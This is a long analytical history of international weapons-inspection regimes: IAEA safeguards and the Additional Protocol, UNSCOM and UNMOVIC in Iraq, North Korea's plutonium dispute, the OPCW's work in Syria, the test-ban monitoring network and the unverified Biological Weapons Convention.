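A clean record could mean that no state was cheating, or that the inspectors were looking in the wrong place. The IAEA's model agreement gave them a wide mandate, covering nuclear material "in all peaceful nuclear activities" of a state, declared or not. In practice, inspectors worked plant by plant, which Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) call the facility-level concept. They tested whether the state's declarations were correct but hardly tested whether they were complete.

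The IAEA therefore inspected countries according to how much nuclear material they declared. Japan and West Germany had large nuclear industries and received many visits, even though they attracted little suspicion, while a country that declared one small research reactor received few. The model agreement let the IAEA request a special inspection at other locations if the information a state provided was inadequate. But before 1991 the agency had never used this right to look for an undeclared site, and without satellites or spies it had little chance of finding out where one might be.

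The narrow focus was partly deliberate. Industrial countries such as West Germany and Japan feared that roaming inspectors would expose commercial secrets, while their competitors in the nuclear-weapon states did not have to admit any inspectors. This resembles the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe, except that the secrets were commercial. Many governments also assumed that a secret enrichment or reprocessing plant would be too large and expensive to hide, or that an intelligence service would notice it.

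A clean annual conclusion from the IAEA could mean little. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports the agency's conclusion for 2024 that in India, Israel and Pakistan the items "to which safeguards had been applied remained in peaceful activities". All three countries are outside the NPT and have nuclear weapons, but the conclusion can still be true because their agreements cover only particular items. States in the NPT had declared that their lists of nuclear material were complete, but the IAEA had few ways to check this before the Additional Protocol of 1997 widened inspectors' access.

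If inspectors have a 95% chance of detecting a diversion from declared stocks but only a 5% chance of finding a secret plant, a state that wants a bomb and can afford a secret plant will prefer to build one. Raising the 95% to 99% will not change that. Safeguards still make the attempt more expensive, because the state has to build a separate, hidden industry instead of taking material from its power industry. That cost was probably prohibitive for most governments. Iraq, an NPT member whose declared material had passed routine inspections, was willing to pay it, and inspectors discovered how much Iraq had built only after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

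## Undeclared weapons programmes in Iraq and North Korea, 1991–2003

When the Gulf War ended in February 1991, Iraq had lost Kuwait, but Saddam Hussein was still in power. The victors did not want to occupy the country, so, as Tanner observes, they turned to arms control, much as the Allies had in Germany after 1918. On 3 April the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 687, which made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. Iraq had 15 days to declare its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 km, and the factories that made them. It then had to give them up under international supervision, and the embargo on its oil would stay until it had done so.

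Two bodies carried out the resolution. The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) for missiles and chemical and biological weapons, and the IAEA formed an Action Team for the nuclear programme. UNSCOM could send the Action Team to sites that Iraq had not declared. Both reported to the Council.

### Aircraft, money and borrowed staff

*United Nations Special Commission*, UNSCOM's official description of its work, quotes the rights that Iraq accepted in May 1991. Inspectors could enter any site without notice, copy records, interview staff, take aerial photographs and send samples abroad. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, called this "the most intrusive verification regime ever devised".

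Iraq soon tested these rights by keeping UNSCOM's helicopters out for three months in 1991, according to the *Compendium of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes* (2007), a history by UNMOVIC, the commission that later replaced UNSCOM. Governments eventually lent six helicopters with crews, and the United States lent a U-2 high-altitude spy plane painted in UN colours. Images from satellites and aircraft helped inspectors plan their visits and sometimes showed Iraq moving weapons parts or destroying them in secret.

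From 1994, resident inspectors at a centre in Baghdad ran cameras in factories that could make weapons as well as civilian goods. After October 1996, Iraq and the exporting country each had to report any sale to Iraq of goods with both civilian and weapons uses. Inspectors could then compare the two reports and visit the sites where Iraq had installed the goods.

UNSCOM had no regular budget. The Security Council had made Iraq liable for the full cost, but until 1996 Iraq refused to sell oil under UN control to pay it, so UNSCOM relied on frozen Iraqi assets and donations. In October 1996 its chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekéus, warned that it would have to start shutting down in January. Oil sales began that December, and 0.8% of the proceeds went to the inspections. UNSCOM spent $25–30 million a year in cash, while governments provided staff, aircraft and equipment worth about twice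 as much, which they could withdraw.

In 1998, more than 40 of the roughly 60 people in UNSCOM's New York office were on secondment from governments. Secondment gave the commission rare skills, since few people have ever mass-produced nerve agent and most of them worked for a handful of states. But most field inspectors joined only one or two missions, and their replacements had to learn the sites from the beginning. UNSCOM also relied on national laboratories, and sometimes on only one, to analyse its samples. Iraq received no share of the samples to test itself, and it disputed several of the results.

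### What Iraq had left out

In April 1991 Iraq declared some chemical weapons and 53 long-range missiles, and said it had no biological weapons programme, according to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*. In June inspectors tried to stop vehicles carrying calutrons, machines that enrich uranium with magnets. Iraqi personnel fired warning shots, but the inspectors later seized the equipment. In September an IAEA team found documents describing Iraqi work on a nuclear weapon. The inspectors refused to hand them back, and Iraq held the team in a car park for four days before letting it leave with the papers.

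These papers described the secret industry that routine inspections had missed. Iraq continued to mislead the Action Team, but according to the Arms Control Association, an American research group, the inspectors obtained a relatively complete picture of the nuclear programme. They dismantled it and removed all the known material that Iraq could have used in a bomb.

About 100 experts from 23 countries took two years to destroy Iraq's declared chemical weapons, according to the UN report *Nearly half a million liters of chemical warfare agents destroyed*. By March 1998, UNSCOM had supervised the destruction of 48 operational missiles, 38,537 filled and empty chemical munitions, and 690 tonnes of chemical agent, and of Al-Hakam, Iraq's main biological weapons factory (UNSCOM, 1998).

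Iraq had also destroyed weapons without inspectors present. In March 1992 it admitted that it had never declared another 92 missiles and more than 24,000 chemical munitions, and said it had already destroyed them. It had therefore left more missiles out of its first declaration than it had included. Resolution 687 required inspectors to supervise any destruction, and Iraq could not or would not produce full records of what it had destroyed unsupervised. Inspectors dug up the remains, but fragments are hard to count. Iraq said it had destroyed more than 1,000 of its 1,550 bombs of one type, but UNSCOM could not account for about 500 of those because too little was left.

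The biological programme took longest to uncover. Suppliers' records showed that Iraq had imported far more growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria, than its hospitals could have used. Ekéus told the Council of his suspicions in December 1994. On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents, but denied putting them into weapons. In August Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the head of the weapons industry, fled to Jordan. Iraqi officials then admitted that they had put the agents into weapons, and took Ekéus to Kamel's chicken farm, where he found a large cache of documents. The inspectors had obtained the first admission without Kamel, although his defection often gets the credit for exposing the programme.

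The new documents discredited much of UNSCOM's earlier work. *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives* (Türk and van Walsum, 1999) forwarded a report in which UNSCOM acknowledged that Iraq had "very substantially misled" it for four years. UNSCOM had to revise favourable conclusions because it had reached them mostly by taking Iraq's declarations at face value. For example, Iraq declared only laboratory research on the nerve agent VX in 1991, but in 1996 it admitted producing 3.9 tonnes (UNMOVIC, *Examples of lessons learned*, 2005).

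Even the count of weapons Iraq started with was in doubt, as it had been in Germany and Korea. In July 1998 an inspector found a document suggesting that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared. If the document was right, Iraq should have had thousands more bombs left in 1991 than UNSCOM had assumed. Iraqi officials took the document away and refused to return it.

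The next month Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either show that banned weapons remained or declare the country disarmed. UNSCOM replied that the duty to disclose lay with Iraq, which controlled the information. The reply was legally correct, but by then it may have been impossible for Iraq to prove that it had disarmed, and it had made its position much worse by destroying the evidence that might have cleared it. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, in which inspectors reviewed their own record, describes "proving the negative" as a recipe for unending inspections.

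### Spying and the end of UNSCOM

After 1995 UNSCOM began to investigate how Iraq hid evidence of its weapons programmes. In March 1997 a special team inspected 17 sites, most of which belonged to the Special Republican Guard or the security services. These organisations also protected Saddam, so anyone who learned how they moved and communicated would know something about how to find both hidden documents and Saddam himself. The inspections therefore revealed far more than whether Iraq was complying, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman describe.

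UNSCOM used equipment and analysts from friendly governments to listen to Iraqi radio traffic. In January 1999 the *Washington Post* and the *Boston Globe* reported that American intelligence had used the commission's work to eavesdrop on Iraq's security forces for its own purposes. The *Post* later reported that American technicians, without telling the commission, had also hidden listening equipment in the system that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's cameras.

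Iraq had long accused UNSCOM of spying, and the reports showed that it was at least partly right. They did not show that most inspectors were spies, or that Iraq obstructed inspectors only because of the spying, since the obstruction had begun in 1991. But UNMOVIC concedes that it was sometimes difficult to show that borrowed staff answered only to the commission, and this doubt applied to everyone whose salary a government paid.

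By the time the newspapers published the story, UNSCOM had already left Iraq. The Iraqi government had made American inspectors leave in November 1997, and on 31 October 1998 it stopped cooperating altogether. It relented under threat of air strikes, but in December UNSCOM's new chairman, the Australian diplomat Richard Butler, reported that it was still obstructing inspections. Butler withdrew his staff on 16 December, and American and British aircraft began bombing Iraq the same day. Iraq then refused to let UNSCOM return, but the common claim that it expelled the commission is wrong. A commission depends on this kind of response to a breach, but the air strikes also ended inspections for nearly four years.

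### UNMOVIC and the missing weapons

In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). France, Russia and China abstained, as the Washington Institute, an American think tank, notes. The new commission kept UNSCOM's powers but changed how it used governments' help:

| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff | Mostly on loan from governments | UN employees on fixed-term or short-term contracts |
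| Training | Mostly on the job | Several weeks before deployment |
| Money | Frozen assets and donations, then oil sales from late 1996 | Oil sales from the start |
| Satellite images | Almost all from governments | Bought commercially, with some from governments |
| Intelligence | Selected staff dealt with governments | Governments could give it but got none in return |
| Samples | Sometimes one laboratory, with no share for Iraq | At least two laboratories, with a share for Iraq |

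UNMOVIC's independence had drawbacks. The commission admits that governments and agencies expect to hear whether their information was useful, so its rule against giving anything back may have discouraged some of them from sharing it. Only about a third of UNSCOM's experienced staff moved to UNMOVIC.

Iraq did not admit UNMOVIC until November 2002, when American forces were gathering in the Gulf. By 18 March 2003, the commission had made 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of which had not been inspected before. It found no stockpiles, but it established that a new Iraqi missile, the Al Samoud 2, could exceed the permitted range of 150 km, and it supervised the destruction of about 70 of these missiles.

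UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (6 March 2003) set out the questions Iraq still had to answer. Many concerned old gaps in Iraq's accounts, such as missing bombs. UNMOVIC's chairman, Hans Blix, had warned the Security Council in February not to conclude that weapons existed merely because nobody could account for them. On 7 March the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, and Blix said the remaining disarmament tasks would take months.

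Such reports could do little to change the mind of a government that was already convinced. Suppose it was 90% sure that Iraq had hidden stockpiles, and thought inspectors had a 60% chance of finding them in those 16 weeks if they existed. When the inspectors found nothing, it should still have been 78% sure. A government that started at 50% should have dropped to about 29%. Blix's request for more time was reasonable, because longer inspections would have made a failure to find stockpiles stronger evidence that there were none. The American and British governments invaded on 20 March without waiting.

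The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led organisation, then searched the country with the freedom of an occupying power. Charles Duelfer, a former deputy chairman of UNSCOM, led the group when it reported in 2004. It concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991, and had abandoned its biological weapons programme after 1995. It found a small number of old chemical munitions, but no sign that Iraq had resumed production. The group also concluded that Saddam wanted to be able to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended.

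Most of the apparent stockpiles were therefore the result of missing records, not hidden weapons. UNMOVIC did not know this at the time, and its March document left open the possibility that weapons remained. But its doubts about the alleged stockpiles proved sound, and it was right not to treat gaps in the records as proof that weapons existed.

UNMOVIC also claims that inspections deterred Iraq from resuming banned work, citing interviews with Kamel and other senior Iraqis. The claim is hard to test because sanctions and the threat of air strikes must have contributed. The best evidence is that Iraq stopped some secret missile projects when monitoring became fully operational, then returned to banned missile work between 1999 and 2002, when the inspectors were away but sanctions were still in force.

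### North Korea's plutonium

Inspectors in Iraq had unusual powers because Iraq had lost a war. North Korea had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty voluntarily in 1985, and its safeguards agreement with the IAEA, which took effect in April 1992, gave inspectors only ordinary powers. The next month, North Korea declared that in 1990 it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged reactor fuel in a single operation.

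Inspectors wiped surfaces in North Korea's reprocessing plant and sent the samples to laboratories. One isotope of plutonium slowly decays into americium. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows roughly when the plutonium was separated. The samples pointed to at least three operations, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium also did not match the waste that was supposed to have come from the same fuel. North Korea had probably separated more plutonium than it had declared, but inspectors could not tell from the samples whether the excess was a few grams or enough for a bomb.

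American satellite images showed two undeclared sites near the plant that appeared to hold waste, which could reveal how much fuel North Korea had processed. In February 1993 Blix, then head of the IAEA, asked for a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites unrelated to its nuclear work, and in March announced that it would leave the treaty. On 1 April the IAEA's Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council.

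The IAEA did much better in North Korea than it had in Iraq before 1991. Despite limited access, it detected a false declaration within months, using chemical analysis and a little intelligence from a member state. Its board could then make a formal finding because it needed only a majority vote. But the Security Council's resolution of May 1993 only asked North Korea to reconsider its announced withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and to comply with its safeguards agreement. China, which could have vetoed sanctions, abstained.

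North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June 1993, a day before it would have taken effect. In the spring of 1994 it unloaded its reactor without letting inspectors select and preserve the fuel rods that could have shown the reactor's history. The United States prepared to seek sanctions and considered military action before former President Carter helped restart talks. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. It did not have to open the disputed sites until the first reactor was well advanced, and construction never got that far.

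The deal kept North Korea from making more plutonium at its known plants for eight years, while IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze. This was an odd result for a theory of deterrence, since North Korea received a reward for stopping after inspectors had caught it. The deal collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of also pursuing uranium enrichment in secret. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002 and announced its final withdrawal from the treaty the following month. Nobody ever established how much plutonium it had separated before 1992.

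### The Additional Protocol

After the discoveries in Iraq, the IAEA's Board asked states in 1992 to report a new plant when they decided to build it, rather than when it was nearly finished. In May 1997 the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a supplement to a state's safeguards agreement that addresses whether the state's declarations are complete.

Besides nuclear material, a state with an Additional Protocol has to declare its uranium mines, research on enrichment and reprocessing even where no nuclear material is involved, factories that make parts such as centrifuges, exports of specialised equipment, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors compare these declarations with satellite images, trade data and information from governments. A state hiding a weapons programme therefore has to keep it consistent with many more records, some of them in other countries.

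Inspectors can also visit more places. If they find an inconsistency, they can usually visit with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a site they are already inspecting. They can take environmental samples there, as they did in North Korea. They do not have UNSCOM's right to go anywhere, because they can visit undeclared locations only for limited purposes and a state may protect commercial and military secrets. But Baker points out that inspecting a suspect site is politically much easier than under the older agreements. These visits can be routine, whereas a special inspection amounts to an accusation.

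Baker finds no known major failure of safeguards in states with both agreements. This is weak evidence, because he counts at most a few known attempts at serious cheating across all the strongest nuclear verification systems he reviews. The states that accept a protocol are also probably the ones with the least to hide, the same selection problem that Downs and colleagues raise about treaties in general.

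The Additional Protocol is voluntary. The Non-Proliferation Treaty predates it by almost thirty years and does not mention it, and the IAEA's Board cannot impose it. More than 140 states have brought a protocol into force. Brazil and Egypt are among those that declined, but refusal does not prove that a state is hiding anything. Egypt objects to accepting more inspection while Israel stays outside the treaty, and Brazil has wanted to protect its enrichment technology. For a state without a protocol, the IAEA's yearly conclusion covers only declared material.

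## Permanent treaty bodies for chemical weapons and nuclear tests, 1993–2026

A state that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention accepts all of its inspections at once, whereas a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty can turn down the Additional Protocol. Governments signed the convention in January 1993, and it took effect in April 1997. It bans the development, production, possession and use of chemical weapons. The same rules apply to all 193 members, including the five nuclear powers that have no duty to accept nuclear safeguards. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, checks compliance. It consists of a Conference of all members, an Executive Council of 41 governments, and a Technical Secretariat that employs the inspectors.

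### Stockpiles and factories

A new member has 30 days to declare its chemical weapons and the plants that made them. Verifying the weapons' destruction is fairly simple, because inspectors can count the munitions, stay at the destruction plant while it operates, and watch workers burn or neutralise the agent. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023, both long after the final deadline of 2012. Neither suffered much for it, because other members could see that the delay came from the cost and danger of the work. Chayes and Chayes would manage this kind of breach rather than punish it. By July 2023 members had destroyed, under supervision, all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical agent they had declared by then.

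Private industry is harder to check because many of the chemicals have ordinary uses. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)*, the convention groups chemicals into three schedules by their relevance to weapons and the extent of their legitimate uses.

| | Examples | Legitimate use | Main rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, sulphur mustard | Almost none | At most one tonne per country, for research, medicine or protection |
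| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard | Small-scale, such as inks and dyes | Yearly declarations, with inspection of larger plants |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Large-scale, such as plastics | Declaration above 30 tonnes a year, inspection above 200 |

Inspectors can also visit plants that make other organic chemicals, since some of these plants could switch to making forbidden ones. They compare the plant's equipment and records with its declaration and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals.

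The OPCW has money for 210 industry inspections in 2026, down from the usual 241. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026) called for restoring the higher number. Roughly 5,000 plants are subject to inspection, so if inspectors chose plants at random, a plant's chance of a visit within ten years would fall from about 39% to 35%. In practice, the OPCW gives riskier plants more weight when choosing, but many plants will still go a decade without an inspection.

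### Managed access

Chemical companies worried that inspectors would carry their recipes to competitors, and governments worried about military secrets. The convention therefore allows managed access, which lets the inspected state hide things unrelated to compliance. The state can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and ask inspectors to choose a random sample of rooms instead of entering all of them. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it has hidden is not a chemical weapon. The convention sets out these methods for inspections of suspected breaches, and states use similar ones during routine visits.

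Inspectors can also analyze samples without exposing a company's secrets. They use a mass spectrometer, which identifies substances by comparing them with a library of known ones. In what the OPCW calls blinded mode, it reports only matches with chemicals relevant to the convention and hides the rest of the sample's contents. An inspector can learn that a pipe contains no trace of nerve agent without learning what the company makes.

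The OPCW also has a strict policy on confidential information. Its deputy director-general described the aim in *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025) as disclosing enough to demonstrate compliance while protecting the rest. Managed access therefore reduces the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. It works best when a breach leaves a trace that inspectors can separate from the secret, as nerve agents do when they break down into a few distinctive chemicals. It works less well when the secret is also the evidence, as with the design of a military laboratory.

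### The inspection nobody has requested

Routine visits cover only declared sites. For other sites, any member can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. That state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country. It can dispute the boundary of the site and use managed access inside it, but it has to let the inspectors in within 108 hours of their arrival.

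The Executive Council can stop a challenge inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. An accused state therefore needs the votes of 31 of the 41 members to block an inspection. If the council deadlocks, the inspection goes ahead. Deadlock does not protect an accused state in the World Trade Organization either.

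Yet there is no public record of any state requesting a challenge inspection between 1997 and 2026. The OPCW's Director-General reminded governments in the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) that the organization's Secretariat cannot initiate any investigation, and that only member states can take decisive action on credible allegations of use.

One reason for this restraint is that inspectors may find nothing even when the accusation is correct. Suppose a government is 80% sure that a rival is hiding nerve agent at a certain site, and inspectors would have a 40% chance of finding it if it were there. There is then a 68% chance that they find nothing. If so, the accuser would still be 71% sure, but its rival could publicize a clean report. The accuser may also have to reveal how it knew where to look, and the rival can demand an inspection in return. Four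 or five days is long enough to move a small stock, though probably not to remove every trace of it.

Governments can also put formal questions to another member instead of demanding an inspection. The United Kingdom and 44 other members did this to Russia in October 2021, after the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with a nerve agent in 2020. The Trench's *OPCW*, an account of the 2021 Conference, records a joint statement on the case by 55 states. Russia denied responsibility for the poisoning.

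Challenge inspection may still deter some states, because a government that plans a secret stockpile can't be sure that nobody will request an inspection. But long disuse weakens the threat. If the government expects a 10% chance of a request and a 40% chance that inspectors would then find something, it would put its chance of being caught this way at only 4%.

### Syria's incomplete declaration

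In August 2013 a chemical attack on Eastern Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, killed more than 1,000 people, according to American intelligence. The United States and its allies threatened air strikes. Syria agreed under Russian and American pressure to join the OPCW and give up its chemical weapons, as AFP recounts in the Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons*. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. A joint mission of the OPCW and the UN arranged their removal during the country's civil war, and other countries destroyed them. Inspectors also verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared.

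But Syria had not declared everything. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), its 152nd monthly report, states that inspectors had raised 26 problems with the declaration since 2014 and resolved only seven. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of chemical agent and munitions that Syria had not declared or inspectors had not verified.

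Chemical attacks also continued. An OPCW fact-finding mission could establish whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them. A separate body that the OPCW ran with the UN named perpetrators until Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. In June 2018 the Conference, where no state has a veto, created the OPCW's own Investigation and Identification Team to identify perpetrators. By January 2026, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*, the team had issued five reports naming those responsible in seven cases. The OPCW's investigators found that Syrian government forces had used sarin and chlorine and that the Islamic State had used sulphur mustard.

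In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons, identify where it had made and stored the ones used in three attacks in March 2017, and resolve the open questions. Syria did none of this, and in April 2021 the Conference suspended several of its rights, including its vote.

In the deterrence condition, majority voting had raised q, the chance of an agreed finding, but the penalty that the OPCW itself could impose was trivial. Syria's dues for 2026 were €4,850, and losing a vote in The Hague probably mattered little to a government fighting for survival. Majority decisions also annoyed the states that lost. In China Daily's *China calls for multilateralism in ban on chemical weapons* (2025), China complained that growing "politicization and division" threatened the OPCW's tradition of consensus. Requiring consensus would have made the organisation more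 united, but a few of Syria's friends could then have blocked the investigation.

### What inspectors found after Assad

Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new authorities invited OPCW inspectors back. Teams visited a dozen sites in and around Damascus in March and April 2025, according to the UN (Global Issues, *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria's chemical weapons stockpile*, 2025). Syria had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW had information on more than 100 others that may have been involved in the chemical weapons programme. By May 2026 its teams had visited more than 20 locations and concluded that at least four might have to be added to the declaration. Samples from barrels buried at one site contained two chemical warfare agents.

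That month, inspectors in northern coastal and central Syria found dozens of undeclared aerial bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Defence24 reports that Syria's representative said there were more than 70 bombs and rockets, and that the find included raw ingredients for sarin.

The OPCW had therefore been right to refuse to call the declaration complete. In Iraq, gaps in the accounts had mostly come from missing records, but in Syria at least some came from real weapons. Inspectors could not have distinguished the two cases from the mismatched numbers alone.

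In June 2026 Syria added a production plant, two storage facilities and hidden munitions to its declaration, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction of chemical munitions from Syria since 2014. The bombs were unfilled, according to Defence24.

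The Executive Council restored Syria's rights on 9 July, adopting a proposal sponsored by 66 states (Qatar Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights*, 2026). The 2021 decision had required Syria to complete all the measures demanded of it first, and as of May it had completed none. But in November 2025 the Conference had allowed the Council to take any progress into account. Restoring Syria's rights was a sensible way to treat a government that had inherited the breach and was helping to uncover it, though it gave up some leverage before the work was finished.

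Even with the government's cooperation, land mines, damaged buildings and destroyed records have slowed the search in Syria. In early 2026 the Syrian army was investigating how 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo that Syria had already reported to the OPCW. Inspectors left the country on 17 March because of threats in the region and returned that spring. In November the OPCW's new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told the Conference that a team had just found equipment probably linked to making or using chemical weapons, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026).

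### A sensor network for a treaty not yet in force

Inspectors could not see Syria's hidden sites until its government changed, but the signals from a nuclear explosion cross borders. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. It has 187 signatories but cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats* attributes the delay to eight states that never ratified, including the United States and China, and to Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023.

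The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would create a permanent organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO. In November 1996 the signatories set up a Preparatory Commission, which uses the same initials, to get the verification system ready. It is hard to show that a worldwide network works without running it, so the Commission's preparatory work now includes operating the network and sending its data to governments every day.

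CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the state of the network at the end of that year:

| Type of facility | Planned | Certified | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seismic stations | 170 | 155 | Record shock waves in the ground |
| Hydroacoustic stations | 11 | 11 | Record sound in the oceans |
| Infrasound stations | 60 | 54 | Record very low-frequency sound in the air |
| Radionuclide stations | 80 | 73 | Collect radioactive particles and, at some sites, gases |
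| Laboratories | 16 | 14 | Analyse samples from the radionuclide stations |
| Total | 337 | 307 | |

The treaty assigns the facilities to 89 countries. The commission needs those countries' help to import and repair equipment, but only 42 have an agreement in force that covers matters such as customs and taxes. Some states that have not ratified the treaty cooperate anyway, including China, where the commission certified a new infrasound station in 2025.

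A host country can also interrupt the flow of data from its stations. The Hudson Institute, an American think tank critical of the commission, notes that a Russian station shut down after an accident with a nuclear-powered cruise missile in 2019. A network of this size can usually still detect tests after losing one station, and other governments notice when a station stops sending data.

### How the network detected North Korea's tests

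North Korea never signed the treaty, and inspectors could not have visited its test site. It carried out six underground nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, and the network's seismic stations recorded all of them. Analysts can calculate where and when an event happened by comparing the times at which its shock waves reach different stations. They can usually distinguish an explosion from an earthquake by the pattern of waves, because an explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, while an earthquake makes two blocks of rock slide past each other.

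Seismic data alone can't prove that an explosion was nuclear, because a large enough conventional explosion produces similar waves. The best further evidence is radioactive xenon, a gas that nuclear explosions produce and that can leak out of the ground. After North Korea's first test in October 2006, a station near Yellowknife in northern Canada detected a tiny amount of radioactive material, which analysts traced back to North Korea using a wind model. The Washington Times (2007) quotes an arms control expert who said this confirmed that the test was nuclear.

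The third test, in February 2013, left a fainter trace. A station at Takasaki in Japan did not detect xenon from it until 55 days later. The amount of xenon-133, one of the gas's radioactive forms, halves about every five days, so less than a thousandth of it remained. Another form decays more slowly, and the ratio between the two gave an approximate date for the explosion that matched the test. The network found no conclusive radioactive trace of most of the other tests, but their size and location, and North Korea's own announcements, left little doubt that they were nuclear.

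These tests were easy cases in one respect, because North Korea wanted the world to know about them. A state that wanted to hide a test would make it small. In April 2026 the commission's head, Robert Floyd, told Rudaw, a Kurdish broadcaster, that the network would detect any nuclear blast of at least 500 tonnes of TNT equivalent, about 3% of the Hiroshima bomb, but that confidence was much lower for smaller blasts. The treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size, including some that are difficult to detect from a distance.

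On-site inspection is meant to fill part of that gap. A team could search up to 1,000 square kilometres for disturbed ground, leaking gas and small aftershocks. But states have no duty to admit a team until the treaty takes effect, and the council that would send it does not yet exist. Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty CTBT* (2026) describes a planned Executive Council of 51 members from different regions. At least 30 would have to vote for an inspection, so abstentions would help the accused state, the opposite of their effect under the chemical convention.

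For now, the commission can only practise on-site inspections. Namibia agreed to host a large field exercise in 2026, the first since 2014. The United States has long been sceptical of these inspections. In 2002, the Bush administration began withholding about $800,000 a year meant for them because it doubted that they would be effective, The Washington Times reported.

### Who pays

Both organisations divide their costs by the UN scale of contributions, which mainly reflects national income. In the OPCW's *Scale of Assessments for 2026* (2025), the United States owes 22%, or €17.6 million, and China 20.2%, or €16.2 million. Japan is third at 7%, Russia owes 2.1%, and the smallest members owe €800 each. The test-ban commission's membership differs slightly, but the American share there is also a little over a fifth.

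| | OPCW | Test-ban commission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Budget | €82.9 million in 2026 | $139.3 million in 2025 |
| Staff | About 500 | 340, from 92 countries, in July 2025 |
| Late payers | 32 members in arrears in November 2025 | 65 signatories had paid nothing towards 2026 by 23 August |

OPCW members adopted a budget that sets aside 40% for verification (OPCW, 2025). The figures for the test-ban commission come from two versions of a CTBTO report (2025) and from the CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026). China and Russia had by then paid part of their 2026 dues. The United States had paid only part of its 2025 dues and was not listed as having paid any for 2026. Its annual share, 22% of a budget of about $139 million, would be roughly $30 million, more than enough to affect the upkeep of ageing stations.

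Late contributions cause the OPCW problems even when they do arrive. It had €3.4 million left over from 2023, and it says such surpluses have mostly come from contributions that arrived too late to spend. It put about half of this into security, partly because demonstrators had broken into its headquarters in 2021. Only €438,000 went into a new fund for the Syria mission. The members want voluntary donations to pay for that mission as far as possible, so the OPCW's most important investigation depends on governments interested enough to donate.

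Inflation slowly erodes both bodies' budgets because members have often kept contributions at the same nominal amount. The test-ban commission's members decided to do so for 2026 and 2027. At 2% inflation, a budget frozen for ten years loses 18% of its purchasing power. In 2021 the OPCW's director-general, Fernando Arias, told the Conference that the organisation could no longer maintain its programmes with frozen contributions. Members voted 102 to 12 for a budget with a limited increase.

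### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, has no inspectorate. A member that suspects a breach can consult the other members or complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action.

The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three sponsors, broke it. In the 1970s it expanded its secret weapons programme under the cover of a civilian organisation, Biopreparat, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but could not prove it, and they had no right to send inspectors. Much of the programme became known only after a senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989, and President Yeltsin acknowledged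 it in 1992. Russia then agreed to exchange visits with Britain and the United States, but the arrangement broke down without the two countries gaining access to Russia's military laboratories.

From 1995 members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to laboratories and investigations of suspected breaches. The talks collapsed after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would expose American biodefence work and commercial secrets without catching cheats.

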